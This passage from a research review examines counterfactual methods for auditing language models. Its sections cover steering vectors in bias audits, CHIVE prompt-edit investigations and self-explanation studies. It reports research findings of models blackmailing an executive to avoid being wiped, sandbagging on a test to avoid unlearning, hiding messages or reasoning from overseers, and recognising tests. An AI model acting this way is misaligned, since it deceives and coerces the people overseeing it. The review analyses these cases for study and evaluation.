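Steering doesn't introduce typos or polish as a rewriter can, but it can have off-target effects of its own. Cyberey and colleagues took their gender vector from sentences that ChatGPT had written to reflect gender stereotypes. If those sentences describe women as careful, adding the vector may make an applicant seem more careful, which could improve the credit rating. It is then unclear whether carefulness is a side effect or part of the model's concept of gender. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raised much the same problem about sex itself.

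The researchers tested for side effects by calculating how much of the variation in credit ratings came from each field of the application, such as credit history or length of employment. Among the five most influential fields, steering changed no field's share by more than 0.01, whereas adding names changed one by 0.07. This is reassuring about the fields, but the test could miss changes to other concepts. For example, a vector that made every applicant seem equally careful would shift all the ratings together and leave the shares unchanged.

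In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects directly in three open models. They steered one behaviour at a time, such as thoroughness, and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. In 33% to 50% of the behaviour pairs they tested, steering one behaviour significantly changed the other, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering with random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

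An auditor can't rule out side effects by checking that two vectors point in different directions, because similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. Similarity also can't explain why the effects are sometimes lopsided. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers express more uncertainty, but steering towards expressing uncertainty made them less thorough. Although Ong and colleagues studied styles of answering rather than race or gender, their results suggest that a random vector is too weak a control for a fairness audit. A vector for another real concept, such as formality or age, would be closer to a paraphrase baseline.

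The size of the steering vector matters as well. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference in activations between prompts that did and didn't demonstrate the task properly. Vectors scaled to that typical difference had little effect. A changed answer may therefore show only that a model reacts to a change in activations that no ordinary prompt would produce. Cyberey and colleagues scale their vectors to the range of signals they observe in a set of validation texts, which should help, but they acknowledge that those texts may not resemble the cases in a real audit.

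Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained a model to track a state through a series of moves, then altered the stored state without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, so it was using the stored value as a state. A loan audit has no comparable rule for predicting what the model should do next if it is using gender.

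### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

An auditor can steer a model by adding a concept to see whether its decisions change. The auditor can also neutralise a concept to see whether a known gap disappears, as Karvonen and Marks (2025) did in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*.

They began with input tests in which models screened real résumés for IT jobs under names and pronouns that signalled race and gender, and were told not to discriminate. In this simple setting, the gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. With these details, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones.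 The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and the largest gaps in the study were about 12 points. Any gaps favoured Black and female candidates. Deleting the diversity-related phrases from Meta's text made little difference.

Asking the three commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. An input audit therefore measures a model's behaviour with one prompt, and an employer who changes the job description may need a new audit.

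Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open models, because the companies behind the others do not give access to activations. They ran a separate set of invented scenarios through each model and compared its average activations for Black and white people, and for men and women, to find a direction for race and one for gender. They then edited the activations at every word and in every layer:

h′ = h − (h·u − b)u,

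where u is the direction, h·u is the position of the activations along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the average position were 2 for men and 6 for women, the edit would move everyone to 4. The edit reduced the hiring gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all of them.

In mediation terms, the edit gives the mediator the same value for both candidates, so any remaining gap is a direct effect. Most of the total effect evidently passed through the edited directions, which a name swap could not have shown.

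The researchers also removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Colleges differ in prestige, so the input test alone can't show that race was the reason. But the same edit, built without any information about colleges, removed most of this preference too. This is good evidence that the models inferred race from the college, unless the race direction also carries something else, such as social class.

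The edit had side effects. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point in two models but by 3.7 points in Gemma 3 12B. With the realistic prompts, that model's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks say that such changes come mainly from correcting bias. But if the edit only moved two groups' acceptance rates to a point between the original two, the average would change by at most half the gap, or 6 points for a gap of 12. Gemma's rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient in general.

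### The chain of thought as a mediator

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for mentions of race or gender and found none, even for 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Given the same résumé under two names, Claude accepted Tamika Williams, reasoning that long IT experience outweighed a mostly military background, but rejected Todd Baker, citing that background as one reason. Race may still have influenced the decision through this reasoning.

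Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this with Qwen3-8B and the same hiring prompts. They collected 500 chains of thought for each combination of résumé and name, grouped similar sentences, and compared Black women with white men. Differences in the kinds of sentences in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions, and the result was significant for five of the eight résumés. For example, calling a candidate overqualified tended to lead to rejection. The 77.5% comes from a regression, not an intervention. It could be too high because a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" predicts the decision almost perfectly but only reports what earlier sentences determined.

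A second experiment intervened on the reasoning itself. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They chose 40 chains of thought that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each chain off after each successive sentence, pasted the fragment into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue from it 100 times. This measures the hint's indirect effect, because the hint can influence the answer only through the pasted reasoning. The longer the fragment, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. Some of this increase was inevitable, because the researchers had picked chains that reached the hinted answer. Still, the gradual rise suggests that the hint influenced many small steps, so a monitor looking for a single dishonest sentence might not find one.

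Macar and colleagues also examined a fictional scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning may include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". To test whether these statements affect the decision to blackmail, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models. They replaced one sentence at a time with a different one generated by the same model, then let the model continue from there. If the deleted idea came back later, they replaced it again.

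Statements about self-preservation usually disappeared after one to four replacements, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail or another response. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outcome distributions was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, had more influence.

When the researchers inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail into a model's chain of thought, handwritten ones had little effect on average, but ones the model had generated for that point in its reasoning sometimes stopped the blackmail completely. The models often ignored or quickly overrode sentences that didn't fit the surrounding reasoning. An auditor who edits a chain of thought with a separate rewriter could underestimate how much the reasoning matters.

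The finding about self-preservation applies only to what the models wrote. Macar and colleagues caution that it does not settle whether the models act to preserve themselves, because a model may pursue a goal without stating it. The emails announcing the shutdown stayed in the prompt throughout, so the experiment could not show what the models would have done without that threat.

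## Explaining surprising behaviour by editing the prompt

Sometimes an auditor wants to know why a model did something odd but has no list of features to test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this investigation with a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). CHIVE edits a single prompt in several ways, collects many responses to each version, and compares how often the behaviour occurs.

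### How CHIVE works

The prompts come mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, CHIVE samples 30 responses from the audited model. Claude Opus 4.6 reads them and rates from 1 to 5 how unexpected the behaviour is. CHIVE keeps prompts that score at least 3 if the behaviour occurs in at least 30% of the responses. Opus also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response. This question stays fixed, so the rates before and after an edit are comparable.

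An agent, also running on Opus 4.6, then tries 5 to 15 edits, some to test the suspected cause and others to test rival explanations. After each edit, the audited model produces 30 new responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the fixed question for each one. Finally, a judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. For their evaluation data, the researchers average five such scores and keep investigations that average at least 8. The judge is also Opus 4.6, so it may miss the same things as the agent, even though it did not run the experiments. One investigation costs about $1.90.

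The paper's main example is a coding error by Google's Gemma 3 27B. A user asked the model to explain a 50-line animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. The model's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses (87%) misdescribed the range.

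When the agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code unchanged, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The rate was 57% with "upper" and "lower" and 10% with "multiplier" and "offset". The agent also renamed one parameter at a time. The model made the error 93% of the time when it saw the function alone, so the animation script was not the cause.

| | "min" kept | "min" renamed |
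|---|---:|---:|
| "max" kept | 87% | 7% |
| "max" renamed | 17% | 3% |

Each name alone raises the error rate only slightly, by 4 points for "max" and 14 for "min". Adding these effects would give a rate of 21% when both names are present. The actual rate is 87%, so the model evidently reacts to the pair, because together they suggest the two ends of a range.

The agent's written explanation is less reliable than its measurements. One rival hypothesis was that the model avoided pointing out a bug in order to seem helpful. The report lists this hypothesis as refuted, even though asking the model to look for bugs lowered the error rate from 87% to 43%. That request clearly matters, whatever the motive. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured rates to test other methods.

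Those rates are also noisy. With 30 responses to each version, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. The researchers therefore count an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moves by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if it moves by 15 or less. The 3.7-point effect of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals would count as no effect. CHIVE is designed to find what decides the response to one prompt, while the loan audit measured a slight tendency over thousands of applications.

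CHIVE also finds unmentioned factors when the audited model reasons before answering. Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times, and in its chain of thought it cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. When the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it 4 times in 30.

### Predicting the effect of an edit from activations

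Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test tools that read a model's activations. They turned each experiment into a claim, such as that renaming the parameters would change the error rate by at least 30 points. An agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Other agents could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
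- a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation
- a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into features with short labels

The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. Each figure is an AUROC, the probability that the agent rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Agent | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
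|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The tools didn't help with claims about Qwen3-8B either. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night searching for better prompts and settings, without success.

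The tools usually picked up both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the agent could already see both in the transcript. The agent needed the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output described such a link for only 3 of 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour.

Some of the autoencoder's descriptions were misleading. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the agent wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the agent had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

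The researchers describe their test as a proxy. Anyone who can sample from a model can run the edit, so predicting its result has no practical use. Auditors need these tools when they can't construct a clean edit, for example to find out whether a model behaved well only because it silently recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues add that most behaviours in their data are simple, such as coding mistakes. A model that writes code to fool a grader may have clearer internal representations of what it is doing. They also excluded steering and other changes to activations because these come too close to running the experiment, so the result is not evidence against those methods.

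The same kinds of tools had helped auditors in earlier studies of models with deliberately trained quirks. Such a quirk is easy to spot because it often shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the causes CHIVE finds are already in the prompt and so don't stand out. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence", which seems right because the tools failed on cases where the answer could be checked.

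### Training models to predict their own responses

The researchers also used the experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations and asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, with the measured result as the correct answer. Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 such questions from investigations by Claude Opus. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B trained on about 40,000 questions from investigations it had run on itself.

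They then tested both models on a kind of problem absent from the training data. Each prompt contained a hint, and they asked the model whether it would have answered differently without the hint. In one test the hint was the user's opinion on whether someone had behaved badly, and in the other it was a cue accompanying an exam question, such as a professor's supposed answer. The table shows how often each model reported that the hint had changed its answer.

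| Model and test | Hint mattered: before training | Hint mattered: after | Hint didn't matter: before | Hint didn't matter: after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 100% | 82% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam | 99% | 83% | 99% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, opinion | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam | 19% | 45% | 1% | 1% |

Before training, the small model answered yes to almost every question, while the large one answered no. Training made both more accurate, but the large model still denied the influence of the user's opinion in 89% of the cases where it had mattered, so an auditor could not rely on those denials.

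On new claims from CHIVE, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it read the same transcripts. Their performance also improved on conversations from PETRI, an automated tool that puts models in difficult situations. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effect of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently named specific edits and were often wrong.

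A model could learn to predict its own behaviour by gaining access to its internal states, or by learning what it tends to do, as an outsider could. To tell these apart, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the researchers found no evidence of privileged access.

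*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. Its researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate observer role, using some training questions generated with CHIVE's method. In tests such as detecting whether the model had given in to a user's opinion or cheated on a coding task, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907, against 0.828 for monitoring the transcript. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers attribute to these models' lack of access to Qwen's internal computation. But transcript monitoring scored higher than both without any such training, so perhaps the training didn't suit these two models. The exchange between Qwen and Llama is a fairer comparison because each model took both roles, though both models were small.

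### The funding email

Predicting which edit matters is harder when a behaviour has several causes at once. Aditya and Gerson ran into this problem in a 2026 study of "model incrimination", which means determining whether a model that did something suspicious had bad motives or was merely confused.

In one scenario, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has to make a company's funding email to investors more compelling. Among the company's files, it finds a legal review showing that the main client, a government agency in Myanmar, uses the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed this use in the email, which the researchers call whistleblowing. They then changed the scenario in various ways.

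| Change to the situation | Disclosure rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 65% |
| Disclosure would seriously damage the company | 64% |
| Legal review says the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Legal review says investors face no risk | 54% |
| Prompt no longer mentions an automated workflow | 51% |
| Ethically troubling content removed | 35% |
| Several of the main factors removed together | 3% |
| Legal review contains nothing troubling | 0% |

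Removing the ethical content had by far the largest effect of any single change, but the model still disclosed the problem in more than a third of runs. Other parts of the prompt also led it to disclose, and the rate came close to zero only when the researchers removed several of them together.

The model's own account gave a different order. When it had to justify its edits to the email in an audit note, it cited protecting investors in 100% of disclosures, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. The problem for an auditor is that the model mentions almost every factor, including ones that make little difference. When the researchers made it rank its motives, it put human rights first, in agreement with the edits.

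### Why one factor at a time is not enough

When the researchers first moved the company's client from Myanmar to Sweden, the disclosure rate fell from 65% to 59%, which was not a significant change. They repeated the move after removing several stronger factors, both with and without a cue that the company was misrepresenting itself to investors.

| | Misrepresentation cue kept | Cue removed |
|---|---:|---:|
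| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Removing the cue changes the 18% rate in the top left by 1 point, and moving the client to Sweden changes it by 5. Making both changes lowers it by 15 points. Apparently either the country or the misrepresentation is enough to make the model speak up, so removing only one has little effect. This is called masking, and an auditor who tested each change separately would probably dismiss both factors.

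Gemma's coding error, by contrast, depended on both "max" and "min", so renaming either one almost eliminated it. Removing factors one at a time works well when a behaviour depends on all of them, but it fails when they can substitute for one another.

The evidence for masking in the email case is only suggestive. The researchers questioned the model about 70 disclosures to investors, which at a rate of 65% would come from roughly 100 runs. If every condition had about that many runs, the fall from 19% to 3% is too large to be chance. But the claim of masking depends on that 16-point fall being larger than the other fall of 5 points, and the 11-point difference between them would have a standard error of about 7 points.

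Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Twelve factors that are each present or absent can be combined in 4,096 ways.

### The AI Security Institute's twelve factors

One solution is to vary all the factors at random and estimate their effects together. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute with 12 factors, 11 simulated environments and 23 models, for a total of 628,653 runs. They measured how often a model did something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI or marking a security alert as spam.

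Six factors were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an AI pursuing goals of its own. These included a conflict between its goals and those of the humans, a threat to replace it, and human review of its actions. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material. The researchers fitted the equation

log-odds of an unsanctioned action = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

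where F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the factors, each c gives the contribution of one factor, and b is the starting level for a particular model and environment.

In UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, giving the model a goal multiplied the odds of the behaviour by roughly 1.5, as did putting that goal in conflict with the humans' goal. Either change alone would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%, or a rate of 50% to 60%. Instructions also had large effects, and strategic factors accounted for about half of the variation that the equation explained. A different choice of factors could have changed that share.

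Random variation partly solves the masking problem, because each factor is tested against many combinations of the others. But the equation has no term for two factors acting together, so a factor that matters only when stronger ones are absent will look weak on average. This problem remains on the log-odds scale. In the funding email, moving the client to Sweden multiplied the odds of disclosure by 0.78 at first and by 0.13 once the other reasons had been removed.

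The experiment also contained few runs that could have revealed a masked factor. To see more unsanctioned behaviour, the researchers included a goal in 89% of runs, a conflict in 75% and some kind of threat in 75%. In environments that varied all three, only about 0.7% of runs had none of them. Järviniemi and colleagues tested a few interactions involving whether the action would succeed, found nothing significant, and did not look further. They expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects and harder to measure. This is a good reason not to search for them, but it is little evidence of whether they exist.

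They took more care over circular analysis. Their first environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they had to rework the scenarios. Suppose a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat. The misbehaviour may become rarer simply because the researcher tuned everything else for the version with the threat. To reduce this bias, they tested their adjustments on randomly chosen settings and models.

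### What an edit to a situation changes

Changing a few words in a loan application can have off-target effects, and editing a whole situation has many more. The institute's experiment created the goal conflict with several paragraphs of messages about a change in company strategy. These messages might make the model pursue its own goal, or they might just draw its attention to the opportunity to act.

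In one environment, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one they often asked for clarification first, which counted as unsanctioned because time was short. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be benign, since a sharper disagreement is a good reason to check with the user. When they excluded this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and goal conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models. That weakens their finding that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict. The institute's summary says the results support reading earlier examples of such behaviour as partly genuine misalignment. The paper is more cautious about motives, and the smaller effects after the exclusions support that caution.

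In the funding email, Aditya and Gerson also changed the recipient. The model disclosed the surveillance to the company's board in 88% of runs, to new investors in 65%, to a reporter in 29% and to the company's landlords in 11%. The two conclude that it discloses mainly to protect people with money at stake. But changing the recipient also changes the email's purpose, and someone writing to a landlord has little reason to discuss clients.

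The researchers checked some of their edits by reading the model's reasoning and audit notes. After they removed the ethical content by having the company track vehicles instead of people, the notes no longer mentioned human rights, and mentions of ethics fell from 84% to 26%, so the edit only partly removed its target. In a variant about displacing people to build infrastructure, a general statement that the operations were lawful lowered disclosure from 62% to 33%, but citing specific laws lowered it only to 46%. In its reasoning, the model relied on legality more often after the general statement, but the researchers don't know why.

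A study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, shows that conclusions can depend heavily on how an edit is interpreted. DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading that if it scored above 50%, its developers would make it unlearn skills instead of deploying it. It underperformed in 60.5% of runs, which looks like self-preservation, but its reasoning showed a lot of confusion about what the user wanted. When the researchers combined edits clarifying that the user had not asked for a low score, the rate fell to 4.2%.

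The researchers conclude that confusion explains nearly all of the behaviour. But one edit moved the warning into a list of past changes to the document, and another surrounded it with more text. Besides clarifying the prompt, both may have made the threat less prominent, which would also reduce underperformance in a model trying to protect itself. The model's confused reasoning makes the researchers' explanation more likely, but the edits alone can't show whether it is correct.

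### Whether the model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects the situation is artificial. Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that the funding email looked like a test. Aditya and Gerson found almost identical rates of disclosure in runs with and without such remarks. They infer that the model noticed the artificial setting but did not adjust its behaviour to influence the result. Such remarks appeared in fewer than 10% of runs, and they excluded those runs from their main analysis.

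This comparison can't detect recognition that the model doesn't state. If the model recognised the test in most runs without saying so, both groups would consist largely of runs with recognition, and their rates would be similar even if recognition had a strong effect.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models voiced suspicion of being tested much more often. Claude Opus 4.5 said it was in a test, or considered the possibility, in 30% of the transcripts they checked, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 46%. Editing the prompt to include a goal conflict raised the odds of such a remark by a factor of up to about 2. Recognising a test could therefore mediate the conflict's effect on behaviour. The conflict may make the scenario look more like a test, and the model may then behave as it thinks a test requires. The researchers considered estimating how recognition affects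 unsanctioned behaviour, but their data gave no strong evidence either way.

A better experiment would make the scenario more or less realistic and see whether the behaviour changes. In a comment published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the CHIVE paper, one of its researchers says this is hard because the most important cases involve severe harm, and it is difficult to give a model a believable opportunity to kill someone. The researcher therefore still expects tools that read activations to be most useful in these cases, where prompt edits work least well, although CHIVE's results reduced the researcher's confidence in those tools.

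## Searching for the smallest edit that changes the answer

A search like CHIVE's can aim for a counterfactual explanation, which is the input closest to the original that would get a different decision.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people subject to automated decisions. In its example, a lender tells a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can contest the decision or try to earn more, and the lender does not have to reveal how its system works.

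Write M(x) for the audited model's decision on input x, and d(x, x′) for the distance between two inputs. The explanation is

x* = arg min d(x, x′), subject to M(x′) ≠ M(x),

which means the x′ with the smallest distance among those that change the decision.

Which edit is smallest depends on how the auditor defines distance. Suppose a lender approves any loan of up to a third of the applicant's income, and someone who earns £30,000 asks for £15,000. Either an income of £45,000 or a request for £10,000 would reverse the rejection. The last row of the table shows each change divided by an assumed typical variation, £20,000 for incomes and £4,000 for loans.

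| Measure of distance | Raise income to £45,000 | Lower loan to £10,000 | Nearer |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Pounds | 15,000 | 5,000 | Loan |
| Number of fields changed | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Change relative to typical variation | 0.75 | 1.25 | Income |

The right measure depends on the case, and Wachter and colleagues don't prescribe one. They often prefer several explanations to the single nearest one, partly because people can't act on every change. For example, being ten years younger might reverse a decision, but applicants can't change their age.

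### Asking the model for the edit

An auditor can ask the audited model to write the edit itself instead of searching for one. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested this with seven open models on six datasets. Each model answered a question, then revised the question to change its answer to a specified alternative. The edit counted as valid if the model gave that alternative when asked the revised question in a fresh conversation.

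Most models nearly always produced an edit. The exception was Gemma 2 9B, which produced one for only 16% of the invented decisions in DiscrimEval and 0.2% of a set of personal descriptions from census data. How often the edits worked depended on the task. Llama 3.3 70B's edits were valid for 94% of film-review sentences, 67% of the census descriptions, from which it had to predict income, and 13% of school mathematics problems.

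In one of these problems, someone fills a box to 2 pounds, triples the weight, adds 2 pounds and doubles the result, which gives 16. Llama 3.1 70B solved it correctly. To make the answer 25, it changed the starting weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer is then 22, and the model answered 26 in the fresh conversation. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have worked. Failures like this reflect poor arithmetic as much as poor self-knowledge, so the film reviews and census descriptions are better evidence about whether models can predict their own decisions.

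Mistral Small 24B's validity on the mathematics problems was 0% in a fresh conversation but 86% when the earlier exchange stayed in context, presumably because that exchange showed which answer the researchers wanted.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tend to produce valid edits more often than larger ones, but in their own table the larger model of a pair did better in 12 of 18 comparisons. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, also found that larger models do better. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and sentence pairs, and the share of edits that changed the model's decision rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, the share was 4% for the smallest Llama model and 89% for the largest. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had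 already reached 90%, so the gains level off.

Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models list the words behind a decision before editing the text. This usually made the edits smaller and concentrated them on words that people had marked as evidence, but it did not reliably make them more likely to change the decision. For Qwen 2.5 32B on film reviews, the share of edits that changed the decision fell from 92% to 82%. An auditor who judged these edits by how sensible they looked would have preferred the ones that changed the decision less often.

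### Edits that are too large or too small

To check whether an edit is the smallest possible, an auditor has to know the nearest input that gets a different decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, built three datasets small enough to find that input. In one, a model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education give only 1,920 possible people, so the researchers collected the model's prediction for every one. The other two datasets, on house prices and heart disease, have four features each.

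They then asked seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to edit each input so that their own prediction would change. They measured how far a successful edit overshot:

excess distance = distance to the model's edit − distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction.

Without instructions on how large its edits should be, o3 always changed the prediction but made much larger edits than necessary. When it had to raise a house's predicted value above $1.5 million, 46% of its edits described the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet and four floors.

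The researchers next asked the models for the smallest edit that would change the prediction and explained how they measured distance. o3's edits changed the prediction only about 40% of the time. Across all seven models, the share of edits that worked on the income data fell from 97% to 36%.

| o3 | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Excess distance, no size instruction | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
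| Excess distance, smallest edit requested | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Nearest change found, no size instruction | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearest change found, smallest edit requested | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

The low excess distances in the second row look better than they are because they include only the edits that changed the decision. Small edits do this mainly when the original input was already close to the decision boundary.

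Mayne and colleagues found that poor arithmetic doesn't explain the best models' failures, because o3 picked the nearest of four candidates correctly in all 1,000 trials of a separate test. Unstable predictions don't explain the failures either, because 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits failed under every wording when the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways.

One clue is that a DeepSeek model, in the 30 samples of its written reasoning that the researchers read, treated the decision-maker as some other system and never considered what it would itself predict. Telling it to do so raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers suggest that models may need training to predict their own behaviour. CHIVE later tried this with partial success.

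Help from a second model can improve the edits. *FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) used a separate BERT classifier to identify influential words and to select worked examples, keeping only those that changed BERT's own prediction. With these examples in the prompt, 95.5% of Llama 3 8B's edits to news articles changed its decision, and the number of word changes averaged 19% of an article's length. When Llama picked the influential words itself, the figures were 93.5% and 61%, and in 64.5% of cases it listed words that were not in the article. For Qwen 2.5 72B, there was still a trade-off between success rate and edit size. The version that succeeded most often, at 77%, made almost as many word changes as the article had words. Versions that made about a third as many changes succeeded 39% to 45% of the time.

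Newer models have similar trouble with medical questions. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues asked six models to make the smallest realistic change to an exam question that would make a specified wrong option correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. GLM-4.7 Flash succeeded 10.7% of the time and MiniMax M2.5 25.3%, although they answered 72% and 83% of the original questions correctly. One successful edit, by MedGemma 27B, doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the correct dose of heparin. GPT-4o mini failed on one question because it changed a man with inflamed bowels into a woman, which didn't change the diagnosis.

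Of the failed attempts, 57% left the answer unchanged and 26% changed too much. The second figure is partly due to the scoring, which counted a change to several details as excessive. Editing one number may be enough to change a dose, but changing a diagnosis often requires editing several symptoms. Another language model, usually GPT-4o mini, judged whether the changes were realistic, and no clinician checked its work.

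### Removing a trait from generated text

Goethals and colleagues adapt the search to generated text, to find which words in a prompt give the output a trait such as toxicity. Because outputs vary between runs, they run the prompt repeatedly, score each output with a classifier, and combine the scores. They then replace a word of the prompt with underscores and repeat the process. If the combined score falls below a chosen threshold, that word counts as an explanation. They also try combinations of words that do not lower the score enough on their own.

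GPT-2 usually wrote negative stories when asked for a "horrible short story about a dog". Without the word "horrible", the average sentiment of 100 stories rose above zero, but many were still negative. An auditor who wanted to rule out very negative stories would have needed a different explanation, and might not have found one.

Some of the explanations are doubtful. In one test, the small open model OLMo turned a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Trump to a debate into a right-leaning article in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "Trump" reduced this to 0, but masking "to" reduced it to 1. For five of the headline's ten words, masking that word alone brought the count below the threshold of 5. Since "to" has no political content, the underscores used as masks may themselves have changed the output, and the method has no control to rule this out.

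Ten runs also leave a lot of noise. Suppose a headline produces right-leaning articles 60% of the time whichever word the auditor masks. Each masked version then has a 17% chance of producing fewer than five right-leaning articles in ten runs, so a ten-word headline would yield one or two false explanations on average.

The explanations carry some information. Goethals and colleagues collected the 20 words that most often explained a right-leaning article and searched for them in headlines they had not yet analysed. The 100 headlines with the most of these words led to right-leaning articles 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the rate to 31.4%, but the researchers did not test the effect of replacing other words.

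They did include such a control in a study of story prompts, where the explanations were whole sentences. Paraphrasing the sentences the method identified lowered the average negative-sentiment score from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31. Almost three quarters of the improvement therefore came from paraphrasing of any kind.

### Changing an event and its consequences

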